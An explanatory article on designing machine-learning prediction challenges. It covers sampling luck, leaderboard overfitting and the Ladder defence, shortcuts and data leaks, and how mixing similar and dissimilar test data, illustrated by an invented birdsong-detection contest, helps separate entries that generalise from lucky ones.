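# Mixing similar and dissimilar test data to tell generalising challenge entries from lucky ones

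## How a prediction challenge picks its winner

In a prediction challenge, a host publishes a task and some data for learning it, and teams compete to predict answers that the host keeps secret. The task might be to name the animals in a field recording or find tumour tissue on a microscope slide. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) define such a contest as a task that independent teams attempt in parallel during a fixed period, with an objective function for ranking their solutions. Most of the group work at Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning challenges.

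Prediction challenges are older than platforms such as Kaggle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to the late 1980s. The US defence research agency DARPA had for years funded researchers who made grand promises about machine vision and translation, and it wanted to know whether any of them were making progress. It began to publish data for narrow, concrete problems and to judge the resulting programs on data that their makers had not seen. CASP, a challenge in predicting the structure of proteins, began in 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that had far outscored all earlier methods on it. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025).

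### The parts of a challenge

The host starts with a collection of examples, each with a label that gives the right answer. In a birdsong challenge, an example is a short recording, and its label is whether a particular species is calling. The host releases some examples with their labels as the training set. The rest form the test set, whose labels the host keeps. Entrants use the training set to fit a model, a program whose internal settings a computer adjusts until its outputs match the labels. They then run the model on the test set. A team's entry is whatever it submits, either a file of predictions or the model itself.

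The data released for a challenge can be patchy, as in BirdCLEF+ 2026, a Kaggle challenge on animal sounds from the Pantanal wetlands of South America. *Can Tokens Compete?* (Miyaguchi, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) describes 522.1 hours of audio. Of this, 344.5 hours were recordings that each targeted one species, and only 2.4% of those recordings came from the Pantanal. The other 177.6 hours came from automatic recorders at 23 sites in the wetlands, and the host would score entries on this kind of audio. Barely one hour of the recorder audio was labelled, and that hour covered 9 of the 23 sites.

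The host ranks entries using a metric, a formula for scoring predictions that it fixes before the challenge opens. The simplest is accuracy, the percentage of examples that an entry labels correctly. Stowell, Wood and colleagues instead chose the AUC for the first Bird Audio Detection challenge, which they ran in 2016 and 2017 and describe in *Automatic acoustic detection of birds through deep learning* (2018). Entrants gave each clip a number for how likely it was to contain a bird. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a bird gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clip without one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect ordering scores 100%.

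*How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the host divides the test set into two parts without disclosing which examples are in which part. During the challenge, scores on the public test set appear on a leaderboard, a running table of the teams and their best results so far. The final ranking is based on the private test set, and entrants learn their scores on it only when the challenge closes. Most hosts also cap the number of submissions per day or in total. Stowell and colleagues allowed one a day for a month and computed the running scores from 15% of the test data.

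*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) explains that Kaggle gives entrants the two parts shuffled together and without labels. Each team predicts the whole test set, and the server computes both scores at once but shows only the public one until the deadline. The proportions vary widely. A challenge on predicting voting outcomes had 249,344 public and 249,343 private examples, while one on recognising spoken words had 3,171 public and 155,365 private. The division is usually random, though Kaggle divides time-series data by date, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, an extract from a handbook for entrants. In some challenges, which Kaggle calls code competitions, entrants never receive the real test examples. They submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden data. The BirdCLEF+ entrants were also limited to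 90 minutes of computing on an ordinary processor.

Challenges keep part of the test set private because entrants learn from their scores. A team that submits a hundred variants of its model and keeps the one with the highest public score has used the public test set to choose the model, so that score no longer comes from fresh data. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives this as the reason platforms introduced the split. Teams are strongly tempted to choose models by their leaderboard scores because their own tests can mislead them. Miyaguchi and colleagues found that across more than 20 submissions, their in-house test scores tended to fall when the public score rose.

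Some hosts separate the two stages in time. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) recommends a development phase with many submissions and a public leaderboard, followed by a final phase in which each team submits once and the host scores the submission on a fresh test set.

In both arrangements the winner is the entry with the best score on the private test set, and usually nothing else counts. The top scores can be very close. Miyaguchi and colleagues' entry scored 0.936 out of 1 on the private test set of BirdCLEF+ 2026 and came 1,894th, so the 1,893 entries above it were at most 0.064 apart. An entry's public and private scores can also differ. *KohakuRAG* (2026) records that the winning entry in WattBot 2025, a question-answering challenge with 66% of its questions public and 34% private, scored 0.902 on the public part and 0.861 on the private part. That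 drop might come from tuning the entry to the public leaderboard, from harder private questions or from chance, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Two senses of generalisation

A score is an average over the particular examples in the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it, for a model *f*, as the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

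Here *n* is the number of test examples, *x*ᵢ is an input such as a sound clip, *y*ᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting *f*(*x*ᵢ) when the right answer is *y*ᵢ. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers. What the host would like to know is the expected error, the average penalty over all the examples that the same source could ever produce:

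$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the model does not depend on the test examples, the examples are independent draws from the same source, and there are enough of them. A private test set largely meets the first condition. But even a perfect estimate applies only to the source of the test examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any wider claim, such as that a model has learned to classify images in general, needs further assumptions about how the test data relate to the task.

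Generalising means doing well on examples outside the training set, but people use the word in two senses. It can mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Stowell and colleagues call a test of this a test in matched conditions, and say it is the usual kind in machine-learning research. It can also mean doing well under new conditions, such as different recording equipment, another mix of species or different background noise. A model in practical use mostly needs the second kind because, as Stowell and colleagues point out, conditions drift and people apply tools in places for which no training data exist. For generative AI, which produces text or images, Sculley and colleagues go further and argue that only success on problems unlike any the system has encountered before should count as generalisation.

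The notion of a domain makes the difference exact. A domain is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital, one film or one recording station. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, assign every example to a domain *d* with its own distribution *P*_d, meaning its own pattern of which inputs and labels occur and how often. The training data are then a mixture of domains:

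$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d\, P_d$$

The weight *q*_d is the share of the training data that comes from domain *d*. Similar (in-distribution) test data come from the same process as the training data, with the same domains in about the same shares. Dissimilar (out-of-distribution) test data involve the same task under conditions that are absent from the training data. In the simplest case, they come from domains whose weight is zero.

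One of the WILDS datasets has both similar and dissimilar test data. It contains photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, and the task is to name the species. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. The similar test set has 8,154 photographs from the same cameras on other days, and the dissimilar test set has 42,791 photographs from 48 other cameras. Koh and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition model and scored it by macro F1, which is lowered by both missed animals and false identifications and gives rare and common species equal weight. The model scored 47.0 on the similar photographs and 31.0 on the dissimilar ones. Its plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the metric. Part of the drop may come from differences in the mix of species between cameras, although Koh and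 colleagues expect that macro F1 would still drop in a stricter comparison. They add that fixed audio recorders present the same problem, since local species and background noise differ from one recorder to another.

The line between similar and dissimilar test data is partly a matter of judgement. Few would dispute the choice in *Time-frequency localization of bird calls in dense soundscapes* (2026), which trains a bird-call detector on recordings from the Singapore Botanic Gardens and takes its dissimilar test data from remote, high-elevation sites in Hawaii. Recordings from other days at the same place are harder to classify. Koh and colleagues count them as similar, but *MAST* (2026), a study of wildlife sound in Indonesia and Spain, holds back two recording dates from its Spanish data and classes them as out-of-distribution.

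### An invented challenge

Real challenges have their own complications, so the following example is a simple one in which everything, including the numbers, is invented.

A conservation group wants software that detects the call of one forest bird. It hosts a challenge and releases labelled sound clips from 20 recording stations in one forest region. For every test clip, an entry must answer whether the bird is calling. The private test set has two halves:

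| Test clips | Number | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 1,000 | The same 20 stations on other days, 50 clips from each |
| Dissimilar | 1,000 | 10 stations in another region, 100 clips from each |

The metric is accuracy. The bird calls in half of the similar clips and half of the dissimilar ones, so an entry that guesses will score about 50% on each kind. Each station is a domain, and clips from the same stations on other days count as similar, as they do for Koh and colleagues.

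Suppose the group had followed the common practice of testing only on similar clips, and one entry came first with 95% correct. That score would not be enough to show that the entry had learned to recognise the bird. The entry might have picked up something about the 20 stations that happens to coincide with the bird's presence, or it might have been lucky in which clips landed in the test set. Anderson-Cook and colleagues nearly ran into a similar problem when they prepared a real competition on detecting radioactive material from a moving vehicle. The first version of their simulator produced data from a single stretch of one street. They realised that this would test whether a method could detect a source on that particular street, when they wanted methods that would work on any American street, so the simulator's developers rebuilt it.

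The proposed answer is to put both kinds of clip in the private test set and score them separately. An entry that relies on peculiarities of the 20 stations should lose much of its accuracy in the other region, where those peculiarities are missing, while an entry that recognises the call itself should keep most of it. An entry is also less likely to place high on both sets by luck than on one, because luck with one set does not carry over to an unrelated set. The similar clips are still needed because a low score on the dissimilar clips alone does not show whether the entry learned nothing or learned something that works only on similar clips. Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend a design along these lines, with a private test set that covers all the conditions the host cares about, including some missing from both the training set and the public test set. *Bird detection in audio* (2016),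 the plan for the challenge that Stowell and colleagues went on to run, promised at least one set of test recordings from conditions unlike those of the released data, and the eventual test set combined clips from a familiar source with clips from the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025) provided both kinds of test data in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, which was about predicting people's brain activity as they watch films and television, and chose the winners by the dissimilar data alone.

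## Three ways to win without generalising

An entry can come first without having learned the task. It may benefit from sampling luck, where the test set happens to contain many examples it gets right. Its makers may have used repeated leaderboard feedback to fit it to the test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Or it may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data and similar test data but is not part of the task. Hosts can deal with the first two using only similar test data, but they cannot detect a shortcut that way.

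### Sampling luck

Suppose that 100 teams enter the invented birdsong challenge and that every entry has a true accuracy of 80%. That is, each would correctly label 80% of an endless supply of similar clips. The host scores each entry on 1,000 independent clips. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

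or about 1.3 points. An entry that the host picked in advance would usually score between 77.5% and 82.5%. But the host looks at the highest of 100 scores, and the highest of 100 independent, roughly normal scores lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + 2.5\,SE \approx 83\%$$

The winner looks three points better than it is. On fresh clips its expected score is 80% again.

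Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give an extreme case, in which 1,000 entries each guess the results of 20 coin flips. Any one entry has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 18%. In a revision of September 2026 they also calculate the expected top score among equal entries with a true accuracy of 90%:

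| Entries | Test examples | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.7% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 91.0% |

The size of the test set matters much more than the number of entries. Luck can also hide a better entry. With 1,000 entries and 3,000 test examples, a new entry with a true accuracy of about 91.1% has only a one in ten chance of reaching the expected top score of the weaker entries.

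In a real challenge the host scores every entry on the same clips, so the entries' errors are not independent. A faint call in heavy rain will defeat most entries, and a loud one will defeat almost none. Teams also train on the same released data and often start from the same published models. Correlated errors make the scores rise and fall together, which leaves less room for one entry to pull ahead by chance. If the correlation between any two entries' results on a clip is ρ, the expected best of 100 scores becomes

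$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx p + 2.5\sqrt{1-\rho}\;SE$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.36, a value that Møllersen and Holsbø use in a simulation, the figure for the birdsong challenge falls from 83.2% to about 82.5%. But the top score varies more from one test set to another, because an easy set raises every entry's score at once. In their simulation of 1,000 entries, correlation lowers the expected top score from 91.73% to 91.40% but nearly doubles its standard deviation, from 0.18 to 0.35 points.

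Correlation helps a host who wants to know whether one entry is really better than another, because easy clips raise both scores and cancel out in the difference. For each clip *i*, let *d*ᵢ be 1 if only entry A is right, −1 if only entry B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The mean of these values is the difference in accuracy, and its standard error is

$$SE(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}$$

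Here *s*_d is the standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ, σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of each entry's right-or-wrong results, and ρ is the correlation between those results. Suppose A scores 83% and B 81% on 1,000 clips. They disagree on 100 clips, and A is right on 60 of these and B on 40. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, so A's lead is two standard errors. A host who treated the scores as independent would get a standard error of 1.7 points and might dismiss the lead as noise. The formula assumes that the clips are independent, but clips from the same recording station often are not. It also does not account for differences between training runs of the same model.

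Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a paired test to a Kaggle challenge on predicting photo quality. They compared the leader with each of the other submissions in the public top ten, using the private test data. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader.

Møllersen and Holsbø also estimated how much luck had inflated the winning scores in real Kaggle challenges. Their method pulls all the scores towards a common value until the average top score in simulated contests matches the real one. In a 2024 challenge on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test examples, the winner's accuracy was 91.16%. They estimated the true accuracy of the best entry at 90.50%, and about a quarter of the teams had scored above that. In a skin cancer detection challenge, the winning AUC was 0.949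 and their estimate was 0.899. Fewer than 2% of the images showed a melanoma, so the scores depended on very few positive cases. The skin cancer estimate probably exaggerates the inflation because it treats the entries as independent. In a third challenge, on cassava leaf diseases, luck probably doesn't explain the result, since the winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%.

The most direct remedy is more test data. The inflation shrinks with the square root of *n*, so a test set four times as large halves it. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* cites a rule of thumb that a test set needs about 100 divided by the error rate of the best entry, or 2,000 examples if that entry is wrong 5% of the time. That is enough to estimate one error rate, but separating close rivals takes more. When Pavão resampled the results of an earlier challenge, the rankings were unstable with fewer than 1,000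 test examples and settled at around 10,000 on most datasets. Some entries score too close together for any realistic test set to separate them. In the Global Wheat Detection challenge, third place, which carried a share of the $15,000 prize, beat fourth by 0.0001.

A host can also rescore the winner on fresh similar examples, which gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on similar data.

### Adaptive overfitting

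Entrants can produce a lucky score deliberately. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. An entrant submits many files of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score better than 50% on the public leaderboard, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up the slight advantage over chance that each of these files has on the hidden public labels. With 100 random files and a public test set of 1,000 clips, the combined file would be right on about 57% of the public clips and on 50% of any others.

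Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them for the public score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the public score improved steadily while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. The false improvement grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the size of the public test set. An honest team that chooses its model by public score also inflates that score, though to a lesser degree.

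A private test set makes the attack useless for the final ranking but does nothing for the accuracy of the public leaderboard, which is the problem Blum and Hardt set out to solve. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The leaderboard stores the lowest error it has published for a team, *R*.
2. When the team makes a new submission, the host computes its error on the public test set.
3. If the new error is below *R* by more than a fixed margin η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the new *R*.
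4. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old *R* again.

A team cannot see small rises and falls in its score, so it cannot learn from them. Each success also makes the next one harder by lowering the error to beat. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions. This bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so a thousand extra submissions raise it only slightly. Blum and Hardt also give a version in which the host does not have to choose a margin, because a submission must beat the team's previous best by more than one paired standard error.

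Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboards from 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality challenge. The rankings barely changed, and in the top ten only a few neighbouring entries swapped places. Little overfitting had occurred in that challenge, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the simulated attack and the proof. A team with several accounts can weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

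### How much adaptive overfitting researchers found

By the late 2010s researchers had reused some test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that much of the reported progress came from adaptive overfitting. Several groups checked and found less of it than they had feared.

Roelofs and colleagues used Kaggle's split between public and private test sets to look for overfitting. They compared public and private scores in 120 classification challenges, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores rose together, whereas widespread overfitting would have raised only the public ones. Among the 34 challenges that used accuracy as their metric, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and was positive about as often as negative. Five challenges had larger differences, and these had very small test sets (one had only 100 private examples)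 or a non-random split between public and private data.

The best submissions showed signs of mild overfitting. In a challenge on predicting insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth had public scores about one point better than their private scores. Unusually large differences between the two scores were also less common among teams' first submissions, made before any feedback, than among later ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Their comparison of public and private scores cannot detect shortcuts, because a pattern that holds in both halves of a randomly divided test set raises both scores equally.

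The other approach was to build new test sets for old benchmarks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image-recognition models for years. They drew new images from the original sources, gave their labellers the original instructions, and tested models from a decade of research. If *S* and *S*′ are the old and new test sets, *D* and *D*′ the sources they represent, and *L* is a model's error rate, then

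$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket measures adaptive overfitting to the old test set, the second a difference between the two sources, and the third sampling error in the new test set.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy across models | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Accuracy of the best model, old and new | 98.4% and 95.5% | 82.9% and 72.2% |
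| Gain on the new set per point gained on the old | 1.69 points | 1.11 points |

Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Adaptive overfitting was also an unlikely cause. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of 30 models, had found the same pattern.

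That left a difference between the sources. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recorded what share of labellers had matched each new image to its category. When they chose the images with the highest agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. When they matched the agreement levels of the old test set as closely as they could, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images came from the same website and had correct labels. But if reuse of the old test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the comparison between models would not have shown it.

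Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about written passages, and found no adaptive overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. Miller offers one explanation, that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. A lucky high score is less likely among a hundred near-copies than among a hundred unrelated models, for the same reason that correlation lowers the expected best score in the birdsong example.

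These studies cover classification tasks and the people who worked on them up to about 2022, so they do not guarantee that the next challenge will be as safe. Møllersen and Holsbø add in their 2026 revision that a winning score can be too high even if nobody has overfitted, because it is the highest of many.

Recht and colleagues tried hard to collect similar data years later, but every model did worse on it. A host who wants a fresh test set of similar data should therefore set it aside at random at the start. Dividing clustered data, such as clips from a few stations, needs more care.

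### Letting a first phase choose the finalists

A challenge looks more successful when more teams enter, but more entries also raise the chance that the winner won through sampling luck. Pavão calls this organiser overfitting, because the organisers are fitting their choice of winner to a limited set of results.

One proposal is to admit only the top *k* teams from the first phase to the final and pick the winner using fresh test data. In the birdsong example with 100 equal and independent entries, the expected top score in a final with ten of them would be about 82% instead of 83%. When the entries differ in quality, the first phase also removes weak ones that might have won the final by luck.

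Guyon, Pavao and Liu, in *Machine Learning Competitions*, worked out how large *k* should be under simple assumptions. They start from a true ranking of *n* entrants and imitate the noise in each phase by swapping randomly chosen neighbours *N* times. When φ = *N*/*n* is small, the best number of finalists is roughly

$$k^* \approx 1 - \frac{1}{\ln \varphi}$$

With 100 entrants, 10 swaps give a *k* of 1, so the leader of the first phase wins outright, and 40 swaps give a *k* of 2. Such small finals are risky in practice because places would depend on first-phase scores, which gives teams a reason to overfit the first phase or enter under several accounts. Guyon and colleagues also found that top-*k* selection does not always improve the choice of winner. They and Pavão both recommend the milder rule of admitting every team that beats the organisers' baseline model.

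Selecting entries in two phases reduces the effect of sampling luck, and using fresh data in the final phase exposes entries that overfitted the first. But if both phases use similar data, an entry that relies on a shortcut will do well in both.

### Shortcuts and leaks

Suppose that in the birdsong challenge the bird calls in 90% of the clips from ten of the stations and in 10% of the clips from the other ten. One entry ignores the bird and recognises each station by its background noise, such as a stream or a humming recorder. It answers yes for the first ten stations and no for the rest, so it is right on about 90% of the similar clips. Testing it on a million more clips from the same stations would not help the host detect this, because 90% is its true accuracy on similar data. In the other region the backgrounds are unfamiliar, and its answers are unrelated to whether the bird calls.

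The table compares this entry with a lucky one and an overfitted one. It assumes that the bird is no harder to hear in the other region and that the original similar clips were the overfitted entry's public test set.

| Entry | Original similar clips | Fresh similar clips | Dissimilar clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest of 100 entries with a true accuracy of 80% | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority vote of 100 random files | 57% | 50% | 50% |
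| Station recogniser | 90% | 90% | 50% |

A fresh similar test set exposes the lucky entry and the overfitted one. Only dissimilar data can expose the station recogniser, and only if its shortcut fails under the new conditions and the entrants have not tuned their models to them.

Some shortcuts come from leaks, meaning information in the challenge files that gives away answers but would be missing in real use. A common cause is randomly splitting data that fall into groups. Pavão gives the example of microscope images of cells from several patients. If the host splits the images at random, each patient has images in both the training set and the test set, and a model can do well by recognising patients. The private test set contains the same patients, so it doesn't expose this shortcut, but images from new patients would.

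One Kaggle challenge made such a comparison by accident. Entrants had to decode recordings of brain activity, and the test set held about 4,000 examples from only seven people, which the host divided by person into public and private data. Roelofs and colleagues list the challenge among the outliers because its public and private scores differed by an unusually large amount, and they give this division as a likely cause.

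Dissimilar data will not catch every leak. In 2021 Kaggle hosted a challenge for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which entrants looked for simulated alien signals in real radio-telescope recordings. Kaggle had to relaunch it with new data because of a leak. In a challenge of this kind, the step that adds the simulated signals could leave a trace in the files. Dissimilar data, such as recordings from a second telescope, would then expose the leak only if the host prepared them differently. If the host used the same software for both sets, the trace would reveal the answers in both, and an entry that relied on it would score well on both.

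## What makes test data similar or dissimilar

Test data can be dissimilar in one respect and similar in another, as the SETI example shows, so a host has to decide which differences to introduce. Useful differences make shortcuts fail without changing the task.

### Three kinds of difference

Every source of data has its own pattern of inputs and labels, which statisticians split into two factors:

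$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test data in *P*(*X*, *Y*), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The shift can come from a change in *P*(*X*) (how often each input occurs), in *P*(*Y* | *X*) (how likely each label is for a given input), or in both.

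In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of bird recordings with a large shift of this kind. The more than 6,800 hours of training recordings come from Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers upload recordings, usually made by pointing a directional microphone at one bird. The test recordings come from fixed microphones that pick up everything around them, so calls are often fainter and overlap. One model's AUC ranged from 0.72 on the recordings from Peru to 0.93 on those from New York State. Rauch and colleagues attribute the low score in Peru to overlapping calls and to local background noise that is rare in the training recordings.

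The mix of groups, which may be stations, species or combinations of the two, can also change. In the domain formula given earlier, the weights *q*_d change while each *P*_d stays the same. *BIRB* (Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for finding bird calls in long recordings, uses field recordings that each come from one region. Xeno-Canto covers more than 10,000 species, but the recordings from Hawaii contain only 27 and those from Peru 132.

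Changing the mix of test clips can expose a shortcut without new recording conditions. In the invented birdsong challenge, the station recogniser scored 90% because the bird called far more often at some stations than at others. If the host chooses test clips from the same 20 stations so that the bird calls in half of the clips from each, the recogniser's score falls to 50%. But the host must suspect the right pattern in advance, because rebalancing by station won't expose a shortcut based on the time of day.

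Finally, the relation between input and answer can change, which is called concept shift. Hamer and colleagues had to reconcile large differences between the species lists behind their datasets. Two species on one list may be a single species on another, so the same sound has a different right answer in each dataset.

A challenge can fairly test a covariate shift, but it cannot fairly test a concept shift that entrants know nothing about. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, give the example of a circle that has label A in the training data and label B in the test data. A model can hardly learn the second rule without information about the test data, so its failure says little about what it learned. They also propose a way to measure both shifts. When wrong answers carry a penalty of 1 and there is no restriction on the model, their measure of covariate shift is

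$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\int \big|p_{\text{train}}(x) - p_{\text{test}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

Covariate shift is 0 if the training and test inputs have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. If only rain varies, and it falls in 20% of the training clips and 70% of the test clips, the covariate shift is 0.5. Concept shift is the share of inputs that would get different labels under the training and test labelling rules. Based on a mathematical analysis, Zhang and colleagues favour benchmarks with a large covariate shift and little concept shift. Their own benchmark has about 232,000 photographs of 80 categories in varied settings. Dogs, for example, appear on grass and in water but are always labelled as dogs.

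A changed mix of clips with and without the bird is fair if the metric allows for it. Suppose a faint sound is three times as common in clips with the bird as in clips without it. If the bird calls in half of all clips, a clip with this sound has a 75% chance of containing the bird, and the best answer is yes. If the bird calls in only a tenth of clips, the chance is 25% and the best answer is no. Accuracy would therefore penalise an entry for having no information about how common the bird is in the new region. The AUC would not, because it depends only on how an entry ranks the clips, and the best ranking is the same in both regions.

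An ordinary classifier cannot name species that are missing from its training data, so testing on them requires a different task. Hamer and colleagues excluded from training every species in their recordings from Hawaii, Colombia and Costa Rica. They then gave each model between one and 16 example calls of a species and had it search for more. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) instead trains each model on exactly the species in its test set, so that a fall in the score reflects the change in recordings rather than a change in species.

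### Data that still belong to the task

Dissimilar test data must still be examples of the same task, however unfamiliar the conditions. Suppose the task is to read a program's source code and describe what the program will do when it runs, and the host releases only Python programs. Testing on more Python programs of the same sort would not distinguish an entry that has learned how programs work from one that has learned only how this sort of Python program works. Testing on Java programs could, because describing them correctly would be much stronger evidence that an entry had learned the general task.

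The Java test is fair only if the host's task includes Java. A host who cares only about Python should instead use Python programs written in a different style and for different purposes. The host can't determine from the data what the task should cover, so they have to decide and should tell the entrants. If the task covers many languages, the host can also release programs in several of them so that entrants can find out what the languages have in common.

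Test data can be too different from the training data to be useful. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a model can hardly handle all solvable shifts at once. Java shares loops, variables and much else with Python, but a language of unexplained symbols might share so little that every entry would fail, and the host would learn nothing about which was best.

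Birdsong has borderline cases because, as Rauch and colleagues note, some species have regional dialects. If the birds in the second region sound quite unlike the released recordings, the label is still correct, but nothing in the training data indicates it. A host could check by asking someone who has learned the bird only from the released clips to label a sample of the dissimilar clips. If that person does no better than chance, the dissimilar clips probably test prior knowledge of the dialect rather than generalisation.

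### Inside and outside the range of the training data

Suppose the training clips contain birds calling from 10 to 40 metres away and from 60 to 100 metres away. Recognising a bird at 50 metres is interpolation, because that distance falls in a gap within the training range, while recognising one at 300 metres is extrapolation, because that distance is outside the range. The range is harder to see with more than one variable. If all the distant calls in the training data come from dry days and all the nearby ones from rainy days, a distant call in the rain is a new combination, even though the training data include both distant calls and rainy days.

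*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) splits materials data in four ways. The first split is random and tests interpolation. The second holds out whole structural groups but keeps the property to be predicted within the range of the training data. The third uses familiar groups but holds out materials whose property values lie beyond that range, as in a search for a material better than any known one. The fourth combines the two kinds of extrapolation.

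However, leaving a whole group out of the training data does not guarantee that a test requires extrapolation. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests on three materials databases. Each time, they trained models without one group, such as all materials containing a given element or all crystals with a given symmetry, then tested them on that group. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. The score was *R*², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always giving the average.

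In the tests on one database that left out a single element, a neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of cases. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so in 68%. To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at how the models represented the materials:

1. They took the numbers by which a model described each material and reduced them to a position on a two-dimensional map.
2. At the position of each test material, they estimated how densely the training materials were packed.
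3. They counted a test material as inside the training range if the density was above a fixed threshold.

In some tests most of the supposedly new materials were inside the range, while in others few were. The examples below come from different databases and models.

| Materials left out of training | Share of them inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Those with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
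| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those containing magnesium | 76% |
| Those containing oxygen | 13% |
| Those containing hydrogen | 13% |

In the oxygen test, *R*² was close to 0 for materials outside the range and above 0.9 for those inside it. Crystal symmetry was a particularly poor guide to difference, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry class while leaving its structure almost the same. Li and colleagues found that error was lower on materials with five or more elements than on similar test data, although an earlier study had presented success on these materials as an emergent ability of large models. A host who used these materials as dissimilar data would find a negative gap and might wrongly conclude that the entry could extrapolate.

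Adding training data steadily reduced the error on materials with five or more elements, but in the hydrogen test, enlarging the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times as large. A random forest, a fairly simple model, had the largest error of the five models on similar data from the main database but came first or second in the tests on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The choice of what to hold out could therefore decide who wins a challenge. According to the final abstract of the study, which *Communications Materials* published in 2025, most such tests reflect interpolation.

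The density method depends on one model's representation of the data, a reduction to two dimensions and the threshold, and density predicts error only loosely. The method is better suited to checking a proposed test set than to providing a fixed definition of dissimilarity.

A host can also expose some shortcuts without extrapolation. A twenty-first station in the same forest might have a background well inside the range of the other 20, and the station recogniser would still fail there because it has learned no link between that station and the bird. But success at the new station would be weak evidence that an entry works in another region.

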